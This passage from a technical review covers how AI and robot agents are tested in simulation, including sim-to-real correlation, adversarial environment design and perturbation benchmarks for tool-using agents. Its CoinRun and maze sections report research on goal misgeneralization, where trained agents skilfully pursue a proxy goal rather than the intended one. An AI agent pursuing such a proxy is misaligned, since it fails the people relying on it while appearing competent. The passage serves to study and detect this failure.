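4. After 240 results for that end of the range, take the average. If it is at least 20, move the end outwards by a small step. If it is 10 or less, move it inwards. Otherwise leave it alone.
5. Discard those results and repeat. Meanwhile, keep training the policy on environments drawn from the current ranges.

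By the end of training on the cube, gravity ranged from 6 to 14 metres per second squared (the real value is 9.8), the cube's width from 4.9 to 6.6 centimetres, and its mass from 36 to 158 grams.

Each attempt on the real hand involved a scramble of 43 moves, which is as hard as solving the cube from that position. The best policy, using a cube with built-in sensors, averaged 26.8 moves and completed the scramble in two of ten attempts. With cameras alone, it averaged 12.8 moves and never finished. After two weeks of training, a policy with hand-set ranges averaged 1.8 moves, and one with automatically widened ranges averaged only 3.8. Much of the final success therefore came from months of further training on more computers.

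The results for an easier task, turning a block in the hand, are more useful for thinking about tests. Akkaya and colleagues scored six policies in simulation and on the robot, with a maximum of 50 successes per attempt. In the table, width is the geometric mean of the range widths over all parameters, scaled so that the hand-set policy has a width of 1.

| Policy | Width | Simulated score | Real score |
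|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-set ranges | 1.0 | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic, small | 0.6 | 21.0 | 1.4 |
| Automatic, medium | 1.2 | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| Automatic, large | 1.6 | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic, XL | 1.9 | 45.0 | 16.0 |
| Automatic, XXL | 2.1 | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The policy trained on hand-set ranges beat the one trained on large, automatically set ranges in simulation, but the second policy did five times better on the robot. The simulated test drew from nearly the same hand-set ranges that the first policy had trained on, so that policy's score partly reflected its familiarity with the test conditions.

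The width column, by contrast, ranks all six policies correctly. To find the width for the hand-set policy, Akkaya and colleagues froze it and ran the widening procedure until the ranges stopped changing. A software team could run a similar test by making the payment service slower step by step and recording where the refund agent starts to fail. The evidence that such a test predicts real performance is thin, though, because the small, medium and large policies are snapshots from a single training run, so the policies with wider ranges had also trained for longer.

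### Comparing simulated scores with real ones

Researchers use several measures to compare a simulator with reality, and the block-turning table can illustrate them.

- *Pearson correlation* measures how closely the pairs of scores follow a straight line, with 1 as a perfect fit. Here it is 0.67.
- *Spearman correlation* applies the same idea to ranks. Here it is 0.83.
- *Mean maximum rank violation* measures how costly the ranking errors are. For each policy, find the others that the simulator puts on the wrong side of it, and take the largest difference in real score. Then average over all the policies. The hand-set and large policies each contribute 10.6 successes, the medium one contributes 0.5, and the rest contribute nothing. The average is 3.6 successes out of 50, or 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1.

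*SimFoundry* (2026) uses the last measure alongside Pearson correlation because a good linear fit does not guarantee that the simulator ranks the policies correctly. Correlation also ignores constant errors, so a simulator that overestimates every policy's success rate by 20 points can still have a perfect correlation. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), a study of surgical robots, therefore adds the mean difference between simulated and real success rates, which is the sim-to-real gap *G* averaged over the evaluations.

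Some recent simulators predict real-world performance very well. *RoboWorld* (2026) replaces the physics engine with a neural network that predicts what happens after each action. For eight policies, its scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.989 and a Spearman correlation of 0.970 with a leaderboard of real trials. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) also reports that its simulator accurately ranked eight variants of one policy on 80 combinations of scene and instruction. *WorldComposer* (2026) reports a Pearson correlation of 0.91 for three tasks.

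Developers ran these checks on their own simulators, and independent comparisons can be less favorable. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) tested five policies that turn camera images and written instructions into movements, using nine tabletop tasks in three existing simulators and on real robots. The average Spearman correlations between simulated and real performance were 0.70 for REALM, 0.58 for VLA-Arena and 0.40 for SIMPLER. Five policies is a small sample, and a random ordering of them would reach a correlation of 0.7 or more about 12% of the time.

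The study also tested whether a change to the environment does as much damage in the simulator as in reality. It varied the appearance of the scene, the layout of the objects, the wording of the instruction and the object the robot handled. For each policy, the most damaging kind of change scores 1 and the least damaging scores 0. These are the average scores across the policies.

| | Appearance | Layout | Wording | New objects |
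|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real robots | 0.01 | 0.68 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| REALM | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| VLA-Arena | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.30 |
| SIMPLER | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.34 | Not tested |

A developer using VLA-Arena would have focused on layout and treated new objects as a minor problem, but new objects did the most harm on real robots. VLA-Arena ranked the five policies perfectly under changes of wording, but its ranking had no correlation with the real one under changes of appearance. A simulator can therefore be good enough for testing some parameters but not others, which a single overall correlation does not show.

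Fine-tuning the policies briefly on data from REALM raised REALM's average Spearman correlation from 0.70 to 0.88. Some of the earlier failures were presumably due more to the unfamiliar simulator than to the task, and would have been false alarms in a test. According to the same study, too much fine-tuning makes policies memorise fixed movements and hides how badly they generalise.

In *RobotAgentBench*, Mao, Cao and colleagues (2026) report the broadest comparison involving current AI agents. They reconstructed a real home in a simulator, replayed movements recorded on the real robot, and adjusted the simulator until the outcomes agreed. They then ran three systems on matched household tasks, with 30 attempts per task in simulation and 30 in reality. InternVLA-A1.5 and OpenWAM-Alpha are learned robot policies. Codex, a coding agent running on GPT-6 Astra, controlled the robot by writing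 programs. Scores are out of 100, with the simulated score before the arrow and the real score after it.

| System | Average of five abilities | Coping with disturbances | Open-ended chores |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVLA-A1.5 | 17.8 → 13.5 | 42.7 → 30.0 | 1.4 → 1.0 |
| OpenWAM-Alpha | 8.5 → 8.2 | 9.2 → 10.5 | 2.4 → 0.0 |
| Codex | 34.2 → 31.9 | 26.8 → 24.0 | 8.7 → 6.0 |

The averages fell by only 0.3 to 4.3 points, and the ranking of the three systems stayed the same. But InternVLA-A1.5 lost almost 13 points on disturbances, such as someone moving the coffee machine while the robot is pouring beans into it. On open-ended chores, the two learned policies swapped ranks. OpenWAM-Alpha improved on some abilities and got worse on others, so its small average loss does not show that the simulator reproduced its failures.

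None of these correlations shows that a simulator would reveal a rare failure. Thirty attempts without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of about 10%. High correlations are also easier to get when some policies are much better than others. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) took its starting positions from the simulator's training distribution, where unusual conditions are least likely. It claims only that a policy that does substantially better in its simulator is likely to do so in reality, and the differences in performance between Meituan's customer-service agents in simulation were much smaller than that.

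Checking individual failures requires matching simulated and real scenes, which are hard to build. *RobotArena ∞* (2025) made this comparison for one task, putting a carrot on a plate. Two policies succeeded both in simulation and in reality. In both settings, the third repeatedly reached for the carrot but failed to grasp it. *RoboDojo* (2026), which pairs 42 simulated tasks with 18 real ones under reproducible lighting and layouts, should make such comparisons easier.

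### Crash rates for self-driving vehicles

Self-driving cars crash too rarely for researchers to rely on counting failures, as they can with the robots in these studies. Testers of self-driving vehicles have therefore gone furthest in combining a search for failures with an estimate of how often they occur. The best-known example is *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, *Nature*, 2023).

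Feng and colleagues search for a self-driving vehicle's failures by controlling the other cars on the road. These cars normally drive as people do, according to a model built from recordings of real traffic. At dangerous moments, a trained network makes a nearby car perform a hostile manoeuvre, such as cutting in, far more often than a human driver would. The network is hard to train because almost every second of driving is uneventful, which leaves it little to learn from. The researchers therefore deleted the uneventful states from the training data and joined up the critical ones, which is why the method is called "dense" reinforcement learning.

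They tested a real automated car on a highway track and an urban track, surrounded by simulated traffic. They report that the method estimates the crash rate 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than ordinary driving would. That speedup would reduce the 100 million test miles in Uesato and colleagues' example of an imaginary car company to between 1,000 and 100,000 miles.

Importance sampling converts the staged crashes into a crash rate using weights based on recordings of real traffic. If drivers in another city cut in three times as often as those in the recordings, the estimated rate of cut-in crashes will be three times too low there. The estimate also omits crashes caused by manoeuvres that the traffic model never produces. Because the surrounding cars are simulated, the test provides little evidence about whether the vehicle's cameras would detect real ones.

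Later work has concentrated on the traffic model. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* (Yan, Zou et al., 2023) describes simulated traffic that reproduces the frequency, type and severity of real crashes, as well as ordinary speeds and distances. Testers can therefore check the model against accident data before relying on the weights it supplies.

### What software has in place of friction

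A roboticist can measure a puck's mass and friction, then randomize each within a range around the measured value. Some parts of a refund agent's environment are just as easy to measure. Delay and noise, the two kinds of variation that mattered most for Peng and colleagues' robot arm, correspond to slow payment services and misspelt messages, and a company's logs record both. Liu and colleagues also point to robotics methods that learn to correct simulated outcomes to match real ones. Production logs could supply the data for these methods.

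Test environments can be more realistic for software agents than for robots, because a tester can run the company's actual order system on a copy of its database, whereas a robot simulator has to approximate every contact between a gripper and a carrot.

Automatic domain randomization moves in small steps and tests only the ends of each parameter's range. It therefore depends on similar values producing similar behavior, as when a puck with a friction of 1.0 slides much like one with 1.1. The first objection to using it on software agents is that there are no intermediate values between two tools with similar names, or between two clauses of a refund policy, so passing with one is little evidence that an agent will pass with the other. Even for a numerical parameter such as delay, testing the ends would miss an agent that fails only when a reply takes between eight and nine seconds.

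The ranges used to randomize software tests also go out of date, whereas physical constants such as gravity stay the same. A supplier can change its payment service overnight, and customers who discover that a certain story gets them a refund will tell it more often.

Even in robotics, the list of parameters is incomplete. Akkaya and colleagues point out that their method cannot randomize an effect that the simulator does not model. As a partial remedy, they used a neural network with random weights to disturb the hand's movements and push the cube, with new weights in each episode. Policies trained this way transferred better to a different set of simulated environments than policies trained against an adversary that was itself trained to make them fail. The researchers attribute this to the greater diversity of the random network's disturbances. A software tester could corrupt tool responses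 in a similar way, but most random changes to an order record produce an order that could not exist, whereas a random push is always physically possible.

The comparison with friction therefore works best for delays, error rates and missing data in the systems around a software agent. Customers are most like the traffic around a self-driving car, where the realistic ranges of behavior came from recordings of real people.

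## Experiments in games and simulated worlds

A game agent never leaves its simulator, so its score can't be checked in the real world. Games are still useful for studying tests because a program can generate as many levels as a researcher wants. The researcher can train an agent on some levels, test it on others, and run it hundreds of thousands of times to find rare failures.

### Testing on new levels

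In the platform game CoinRun, a character starts at the left end of a level and has to avoid obstacles to reach a coin at the right end, which is the only source of reward. A program builds each level from a number, so there are about four billion possible levels. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and one agent on an unlimited supply. It then compared their success rates on the training levels and on new ones, averaging over 10,000 attempts. The table gives the results for a small neural network and a deeper one.

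| Training levels | Small network, training levels | Small network, new levels | Deeper network, training levels | Deeper network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 67% | 99% | 67% |
| 1,000 | 96% | 73% | 98% | 85% |
| 4,000 | 90% | 78% | 98% | 96% |
| 16,000 | 89% | 88% | 98% | 98% |
| Unlimited | 91% | 90% | 98% | 98% |

A tester who reused the 100 training levels would have seen a failure rate of about 1%, although the rate on new levels was 33%. The gap closed as the training set grew, faster for some networks and games than for others. In a maze game, an agent trained on 16,000 mazes solved 99% of them but only 87% of new ones. The gap disappeared at around 128,000 training mazes.

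*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the experiment to Procgen, a set of 16 generated games. Agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels to do as well on new levels as on those they had trained on. In another experiment, agents always played the same levels in the same order, moving to the next level only after completing the current one. Most became competent at the first several levels. Shuffling the levels showed that the agents had learned almost nothing that worked elsewhere.

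These networks started with no knowledge, so the number of levels they needed is a poor guide to how many cases a language model would need. But the danger of reusing cases also applies to language models. A team that keeps adjusting its refund agent until it passes a fixed list of conversations is in much the same position as the researchers were before they shuffled the levels.

### The coin that never moved

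Randomly generated levels differ only in the features that the generator varies. CoinRun's generator changed the layout and the obstacles but always put the coin at the right end, so an agent could get full reward by learning either to collect the coin or to go right.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) tested whether an agent had learned to get the coin or to run to the end of the level. They trained it on 100,000 ordinary levels, where the coin was at the end, and tested it on levels with the coin in a random place that it could reach. The agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

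The success rate alone understates the problem. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the *CoinRun* test on 50,000 levels, and the agent got the coin in 59% of them. They also ran a program that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right. It got the coin 55.5% of the time because the coin was often in its path. The trained agent's small advantage may have come from avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it.

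The agent had a 41% chance of missing a randomly placed coin, so six levels would be enough for a 96% chance of seeing at least one miss. A million levels with the coin in its usual place would not have shown that the agent was ignoring it. But such a short test is possible only once somebody has thought of moving the coin. Lee Sharkey, one of Langosco's co-authors, came up with the idea, and the team was already looking for this kind of failure.

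The same was true of two related tests. The first adapts a proposal by Hubinger. The researchers trained an agent in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. The second test follows a suggestion by Barnett. The researchers trained an agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys and rewarded it for opening chests, each of which used up a key. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect keys it had no use for.

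A little variety in training can prevent the problem. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much better at pursuing it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a replication, found that training with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. The maze agent, however, kept relying on location until the cheese had appeared across quite a large region. So there is no general rule for how much variety is enough.

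If 2% of the levels in a 1,000-level test had a moved coin, the original agent would miss about eight of those 20 coins, which would lower its overall score by less than one percentage point. A drop that small is easy to overlook, so testers would have to look at the failures, or at least report the score separately for each value of the parameter.

A refund agent trained in simulation could learn a similar shortcut. If every simulated customer who is owed a refund attaches a photo and no other customer does, the agent may learn to pay whenever it sees a photo. It would then pass any number of new test cases from the same generator.

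### How adversarial environment design works

A person had to think of moving the coin. Adversarial environment design automates part of this work by searching for environments where the agent has high regret (the best achievable score minus the agent's own). The main methods, which researchers developed for training, differ in where they get their environments.

PAIRED, the method of Dennis and colleagues, trains a neural network to build them. There are three players: the adversary, which designs environments; the protagonist, which is the agent that the researchers actually want to train; and the antagonist, a second agent. Each round goes as follows:

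1. The adversary sets the parameters of an environment, such as the positions of the walls in a maze.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each attempt that environment several times.
3. The program estimates regret as the antagonist's best score minus the protagonist's average score.
4. Training rewards the adversary and the antagonist for making this number larger, and the protagonist for making it smaller.

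If the antagonist scores 0, 60 and 100 in a maze and the protagonist scores 0, 20 and 40, the estimate is the antagonist's best score minus the protagonist's average, or 100 − 20 = 80. If the adversary walls off the goal, both agents score zero, so the adversary gets no reward. As the protagonist learns to solve the easy mazes, the adversary has to build harder ones that the antagonist can still solve. Randomly placed walls rarely form a maze-like structure.

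According to Dennis and colleagues, using the antagonist's best score reduces noise. But it can also reward luck. In the earlier example, a customer has two identical lamps on order and will not say which one to refund, so an agent that guesses is right half the time. Over several attempts, the antagonist's best result is almost always a success, while the protagonist cannot average more than 50%. The estimate therefore stays near 50 points however good the protagonist becomes.

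*Prioritized Level Replay* (2020) chooses training levels without a trained designer. At each step, the program either draws a new random level or replays one the agent has already seen. After every attempt, it scores the level by how much the agent could still learn from it, and it replays high-scoring levels more often. Levels not played recently also get a higher chance of replay, because their scores date from an earlier version of the agent. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) contrasts this method, which adapts quickly but only selects among levels, with PAIRED, which creates levels but adapts slowly. It also modifies replay so that PAIRED's theoretical guarantee applies at equilibrium. In the modified version, the agent trains only on replayed levels, and the program uses new levels only to score them.

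ACCEL, from *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022), adds an editing step. It makes small random changes, such as moving an object, to a level the agent has just replayed, then runs the agent on the edited level. If the edited level scores high enough, it joins the collection and may be edited again. Difficult levels can develop from simple ones this way. The whole process runs on a single desktop graphics card.

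ACCEL's editing step would be the easiest to use for testing a software agent because it doesn't need a second agent or a trained designer. A tester could take a conversation in which the refund agent nearly paid the wrong person, change one detail, and keep the new version if the agent does worse. As with the coin, though, the program can change only details that somebody has made editable.

### Problems with the regret estimates

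Replay and ACCEL have no antagonist to compare the agent with, so they approximate regret. The two common approximations both use the agent's value function, a part of the network that predicts future reward. *Maximum Monte Carlo* takes the highest score the agent has achieved on the level and subtracts the predicted score, averaged over the steps of an attempt. *Positive value loss* averages how far the results exceeded the predictions, counting steps where they fell short as zero.

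The first definition has a weakness. If the agent has always scored zero on a level, its highest score there is also zero, so the estimated regret is zero or less. A level that the agent always fails because of a correctable mistake then looks the same as an impossible one.

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, tested what the estimates correlate with in practice. They built JaxNav, a game in which simulated robots navigate using distance sensors, and collected 2,500 levels spread evenly between those a trained agent always failed and those it always solved. An estimate that is useful for training should be higher for the levels in between. Maximum Monte Carlo had no correlation with how close a level was to this middle range, and a slight correlation with the success rate. Positive value loss did a little better, but it was so noisy that it was also high for levels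 the agent had already mastered. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the value function caused these problems, because an agent that sees little of its surroundings has trouble predicting its score.

When several robots shared the space, the latest methods did no better than plain domain randomization. Regret itself was still a useful measure, because training worked well in settings simple enough to calculate it exactly. The detailed comparison used one trained agent in one game, so the regret estimates might be better in settings where the score is easier to predict.

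Their own method draws thousands of random levels, runs the agent on them, and keeps those with the highest value of *s*(1 − *s*), where *s* is the agent's success rate on a level. The agent then trains on a mixture of these and new random levels. This beat randomization, replay and ACCEL in all four settings they tried. However, the same score is a poor way to choose levels for testing, for the reason given earlier.

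Their method of evaluating the trained agents is more useful to a tester. They drew 10,000 random levels known to be solvable, ran the agent ten times on each, and picked out the worst few per cent. Then they ran the agent again on those levels and reported only the new results. The second round corrects for bad luck in the first. An agent with a 90% chance of success on every level would, by chance alone, succeed only about 58% of the time on the 1% of levels where it appeared to do worst. In the second round its success rate would return to 90%, whereas the rate on a level with a real problem would stay low. A team that searches thousands of conversations for its refund agent's worst cases needs to rerun those cases for the same reason.

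Later work has refined the criticism but has not settled which score is best. Monette and colleagues replaced *s*(1 − *s*) with the variance of the agent's scores, which is equal in pass-or-fail games but also works where scores vary by degree. Their method outperformed earlier ones in two of three environments.

Furelos-Blanco, Pert and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Fixed Tasks*, found a setting where plain randomization fails badly. They generated buildings and instructions, such as going to a ball and then to a red square, and paired them at random. Most pairs were impossible, often because the building lacked an object mentioned in the instruction. Agents trained on random pairs solved almost nothing, while those trained with replay or ACCEL did far better. ACCEL did well even when it started with single rooms containing one object and built everything else by editing.

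This is compatible with Rutherford and colleagues' findings, because even a rough estimate of regret helps when it is mainly used to discard impossible environments, and it may add little when most random environments are solvable. The criticised estimates are still used as the standard examples, as in the description of level replay in *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026).

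Neither estimate helps much with a software agent, because a language model does not normally come with a value function that a tester can read. A tester can instead run the agent repeatedly in one environment and count the failures, because the agent, unlike one in training, stays the same between runs.

### Searching for failures in finished agents

Uesato and colleagues give the clearest figures for how much a search can save. To find a failure, they drew many starting conditions at random, ran the agent only on the one that their failure predictor (described earlier) rated riskiest, and repeated this until the agent failed. In one task, the agent drove a simulated car and failed if it hit a wall, and in the other, it controlled a simulated humanoid and failed if the humanoid fell over. The first two rows give medians over five agents.

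| Aim | Runs with random sampling | Runs with search |
|---|---|---|
| Find one crash (car) | 1,000 | 5 |
| Find one fall (humanoid) | 110,000 | 33 |
| Estimate the crash rate to within a factor of three, with 95% reliability | 11,000 | 750 |
| Estimate the fall rate to within a factor of three, with 95% reliability | 510,000 | 15,000 |

Search saves much less testing when the aim is to estimate the agent's failure rate. Finding a failure takes only one bad starting condition, but a reliable estimate needs samples of all the ways the agent fails.

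The saving in time is also smaller than the saving in runs. On average, random sampling took 77 hours to find a fall and the search took 6 minutes, but training the predictor took another 70 minutes. Including training, the search was about 61 times faster for the humanoid and 27 times faster for the car.

Uesato and colleagues also tried a simpler method: rerunning the starting conditions that had caused failures during training, much as software teams retest for old bugs after every change. For the humanoid, this took a median of 10,000 runs to find a failure, fewer than random sampling but about 300 times as many as the predictor needed. It found no failures for one of the five agents, presumably because that agent had learned to handle those conditions but still failed in others.

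Random testing may not even show which of several agents is safest. The researchers compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent saved at different points in training. In random testing, 36 of them never failed, so the results couldn't be used to choose between those 36. The search found failures in the weaker ones, and the version selected using the search was more than three times as reliable as the one selected using random testing.

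All these searches tested the agent only under conditions it had seen in training. They could therefore find only failures that can happen in ordinary use of the simulator, not failures like the one caused by moving the coin.

A search may also keep returning the same failure. Samvelyan (2024), in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, addresses this problem in a study of TiZero, an agent that controls a team in a football video game. Each environment is an arrangement of the players and the ball. The search divides the pitch into 160 cells by ball position. For each cell, it keeps the arrangement with the highest regret found so far, where regret is the gap between the scores of TiZero and a reference agent. It repeatedly picks a stored arrangement, changes it slightly, and lets both agents play from there. If the new arrangement has higher regret than the one stored for that cell, it replaces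 it.

The result is a map of TiZero's weaknesses across the pitch, including situations in which it was caught offside. The reference agent did better from the same positions, so better play was possible. For a refund agent, the map's cells might be combinations of language and reason for complaint, which would stop the search from returning many versions of the same double payment.

### Separating mistakes from impossible tasks

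Without a reference agent, a tester needs another way to tell whether a failed task was possible. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (Mehta, Anand and colleagues, 2025) presents AIProbe, which checks this with a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal.

AIProbe generates environments and tasks by Latin hypercube sampling. To draw 100 samples, it divides the range of each parameter into 100 equal intervals and takes one value from each. Plain random sampling would leave about 37 of those intervals empty. The planner then tries sequences of actions in the simulator, and AIProbe runs the agent on the same tasks. If the planner succeeds and the agent does not, the agent made a mistake, but if no plan exists, the task was impossible.

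The table gives averages for 10,000 configurations in four simulated worlds. In the first, an aircraft has to avoid a collision, and in the second, three agents have to reach three landmarks without bumping into each other.

| World | Solvable | Impossible | Undecided | Agent's failures on solvable tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 9,975 | 25 | 0 | 263 |
| Shared navigation | 9,939 | 48 | 13 | 98 |
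| Flappy Bird | 1,375 | 933 | 7,692 | 268 |
| Grid with lava | 3,185 | 6,815 | 0 | 0 |

The lava world best shows why the planner is useful. The agent failed 68% of the tasks, but all of those tasks were impossible, for example because lava blocked the only route. Counting failures alone would have produced 6,815 false alarms and found no real faults. When the researchers removed lava from the agent's model of the world, it failed about 2,100 of the 3,185 solvable tasks, so the method could also detect a real fault.

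Mehta and colleagues compared AIProbe with two programs, MDPFuzz and CureFuzz, that search for failures by altering earlier test cases. AIProbe found more distinct failures in four of five worlds, although the other programs ran for 12 hours per starting set and tried many more cases. AIProbe found 7,880 failures in a simulated walking robot, while CureFuzz found 658 and MDPFuzz found 126.

This is weaker evidence against searching than it looks. The walking robot failed in 79% of AIProbe's configurations, and failures that common are easy to find without a clever search. Uesato and colleagues' humanoid fell once in 110,000 runs, so 10,000 evenly spread samples would most likely have missed it. The lava grid was the only world where CureFuzz found more failures, with over 213,000. Most of these were probably impossible tasks too, since the agent made no mistakes on the solvable tasks that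 AIProbe generated. The aircraft results need particular caution, because Mehta and colleagues count 54 failures for the unmodified agent in one comparison and 483 in another.

The planner is also the method's main limitation. In Flappy Bird, it ran out of time on over three-quarters of the configurations, even with 90 minutes for each. It could not handle the walking robot because the same actions did not always lead to exactly the same result. In the lamp refund example, a planner that can try refunding both lamps would have the same unfair advantage as the script that knew which lamp the customer meant.

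A refund desk would suit a planner better than Flappy Bird in some ways. It has few possible actions, and a tester can restore the order database after each attempt. The customer is harder to reproduce, because a language model playing the part may answer the same question differently each time. A scripted customer would make the results repeatable but remove much of the variety the test was meant to add.

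## Experiments that perturb the environments of software agents

A tester without a planner or a reference agent can still take a task that an agent completes correctly, change one thing about it, and run the agent again. Researchers call this change a perturbation. If the correct action stays the same, any new failure must come from either the change or chance. In recent experiments, agents have lost between almost nothing and more than half of their score. The loss depended on the model and on whether the test let the agent recover from an error.

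### Twenty-two changes to a tool call

Zhou and colleagues built their benchmark from 199 tasks in five existing benchmarks. In each task, a model reads a request and a short list of tools and must write the correct tool call. They applied 22 perturbations, which produced 3,522 altered tasks, and scored 21 models with fixed rules instead of a judge model. The perturbations form four groups, one for each part of the agent loop.

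| Group | Example | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | The request contains two to four typing errors, such as "teh" for "the" | Under 5 points |
| Action | The list contains a second tool with the same name as the right one but the wrong parameters | About 15 points |
| Reward | The user asks for a cheap option, and a decoy has "Budget" in its name but a higher cost in its description | About 40 points |
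| Transition | The first tool call returns a message that the tool timed out, and the model gets one more turn | About 30 points |

These tasks involve no payments, so the reward perturbations add a cost or a response time to the tools' descriptions. The agents' most common mistake was picking the decoy because of its name.

The observation figure understates the harm from typing errors because it averages them with three kinds of paraphrase. Typing errors lowered accuracy by 3 to 13 points, depending on the model, while rewording a tool's description lowered it by almost nothing. With only 199 tasks, a drop of less than about nine points in any one model could be due to chance, but all 21 models lost accuracy.

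Larger models did not reliably do better. Tool errors lowered the score of LoopTool, a family of models trained to use tools, by 30 points at 8 billion parameters and by 40 points at 32 billion. The larger model started from a higher score but completed fewer tasks after an error (38%, compared with 42%). Among three sizes of Qwen3, the middle one recovered most often.

### When the perturbation changes the right answer

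Two of the six reward perturbations did far more damage than the others, and both changed which tool counted as correct. In one task, the model must find the capital of Brazil, and the correct tool in the original version is `country_info.capital`. The altered version keeps that tool but adds another called `cou_info.cap`, and only a call to the new one counts as correct. A model that keeps using `country_info.capital` gets no credit, although nothing in the request rules that tool out. Zhou and colleagues call this name bias because the model could have identified the intended tool from its description, but a company might reasonably consider the original call correct.

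Without these two perturbations, the average loss in the reward group falls from 41 to 31 points. For o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model and the only closed model in the test, it falls from 33 to 13 points.

Scoring tool errors raises a similar problem. The next table gives the loss for each error message, with averages calculated from the results for individual models.

| Message after the first call | Average loss, 21 models | Loss, o4-mini |
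|---|---|---|
| The response could not be parsed | 14 | 4 |
| The tool timed out | 15 | 9 |
| The server failed | 23 | 10 |
| The response did not match the declared format | 30 | 19 |
| Too many requests | 43 | 64 |
| The credentials are invalid or expired | 49 | 61 |

Zhou and colleagues' figures show large differences between error types, although they describe these differences as small compared with those between models. The two most damaging messages, for expired credentials and too many requests, are also the ones after which an immediate retry makes least sense. A person would get new credentials in the first case and wait in the second. The benchmark gives credit only for a correct tool call on the next turn, so a model that told the user about the expired credentials scored zero.

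Each of these errors also disappears after one attempt, which makes the test easier than a real outage. When the researchers let a timeout recur up to three times, one 3-billion-parameter model's recovery rate fell from 47.7% to 14.6%. They also added typing errors to tasks with a misleading tool, and the same model scored 6.9% with or without the typing errors. That score left little room to fall, so the result does not show whether combinations of conditions cause failures that single conditions do not.

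### Training on perturbed tasks

Zhou and colleagues also asked whether training on varied tasks helps with conditions not included in the training. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B, with a published reinforcement learning recipe, but replaced each of the recipe's roughly 4,000 ordinary tasks with a perturbed one. They drew evenly from the 16 perturbations that only change text and deliberately left out tool errors.

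| | Trained on ordinary tasks | Trained on perturbed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without perturbation | 63.8% | 64.3% |
| Loss from observation changes | 2.0 points | 0.9 points |
| Loss from action changes | 14.3 points | 14.7 points |
| Loss from reward changes | 45.0 points | 33.1 points |
| Loss from tool errors | 31.5 points | 23.1 points |

The loss from tool errors shrank by about 27%, even though the model's training included no tool errors. A separate training run that mixed ordinary and perturbed tasks in equal parts gave almost the same result (23.2 points), so the improvement is probably not due to a single lucky run.

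The model's failures suggest that this happened because perturbed training made it more persistent. After ordinary training, it failed 808 tasks with tool errors, and in 380 of them it gave up without making another call. After perturbed training, it failed 702 and gave up in about 240. Failures from wrong calls increased slightly, from 428 to about 462.

Retrying a failed call is useful when the tool only looks something up. But if a payment service issues a refund and then times out, the agent should check whether the payment went through before trying again. This benchmark would give full marks for retrying immediately and none for checking first, so a developer who used it to select agents could end up with one that refunds customers twice.

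In a further experiment, training only on observation and action changes raised accuracy on unfamiliar reward changes from 18.8% to 23.0%. Accuracy reached 30.3% when a training set of the same size included reward changes.

### Finding the right button

*GUI-Perturbed* tests one step at a time. The model receives a screenshot and an instruction and has to give the position of the right button or field. The researchers took 390 steps from saved web pages and rendered each page in four versions: the original, one with shuffled buttons and new styling, one at 70% zoom, and one with smaller text. For every step, they also wrote one instruction that names the target ("click the Submit button") and one that locates it by a neighbour ("click the button above Email").

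They tested three models with 7 billion parameters, all descended from Qwen2.5-VL. The table shows how often each one hit the target.

| Model | Named target | Target located by neighbour | Named, 70% zoom | Located by neighbour, 70% zoom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 86.9% | 45.0% | 83.6% | 40.1% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 91.0% | 35.0% | 84.9% | 29.6% |
| GTA1 | 92.8% | 65.8% | 89.2% | 57.8% |

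Changing the instruction lowered scores by 27 to 56 points. UI-TARS-1.5, which its developers had trained further on a large amount of screen data, was better than Qwen2.5-VL at finding named targets and worse at finding them by position. Letting it reason in writing before answering narrowed its gap from 63 points to 49. Written reasoning made GTA1's results worse with both kinds of instruction.

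The second instruction arguably sets a different task, since the model has to work out a spatial relation that the first doesn't mention. The researchers reviewed every step by hand and discarded those with ambiguous instructions, so each task still has one right answer. The weakness matters more in deployment if people, or the planning part of an agent, often phrase instructions this way, which a company could check by counting such instructions in its own logs.

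Zooming out is a more ordinary change, and it lowered scores by 3 to 8 points. Models sometimes clicked where the target would have been at normal size. New styling had almost no effect on the average score, but it changed many individual results. Across 4,680 comparisons, zoom turned 485 hits into misses and 241 misses into hits. Styling turned 378 hits into misses and 320 misses into hits, so the two perturbations changed nearly the same number of outcomes. Some of these changes may be due to chance, but a team that looked only at average scores would conclude that a redesign of its website was safe, even though it might break some tasks and repair others.

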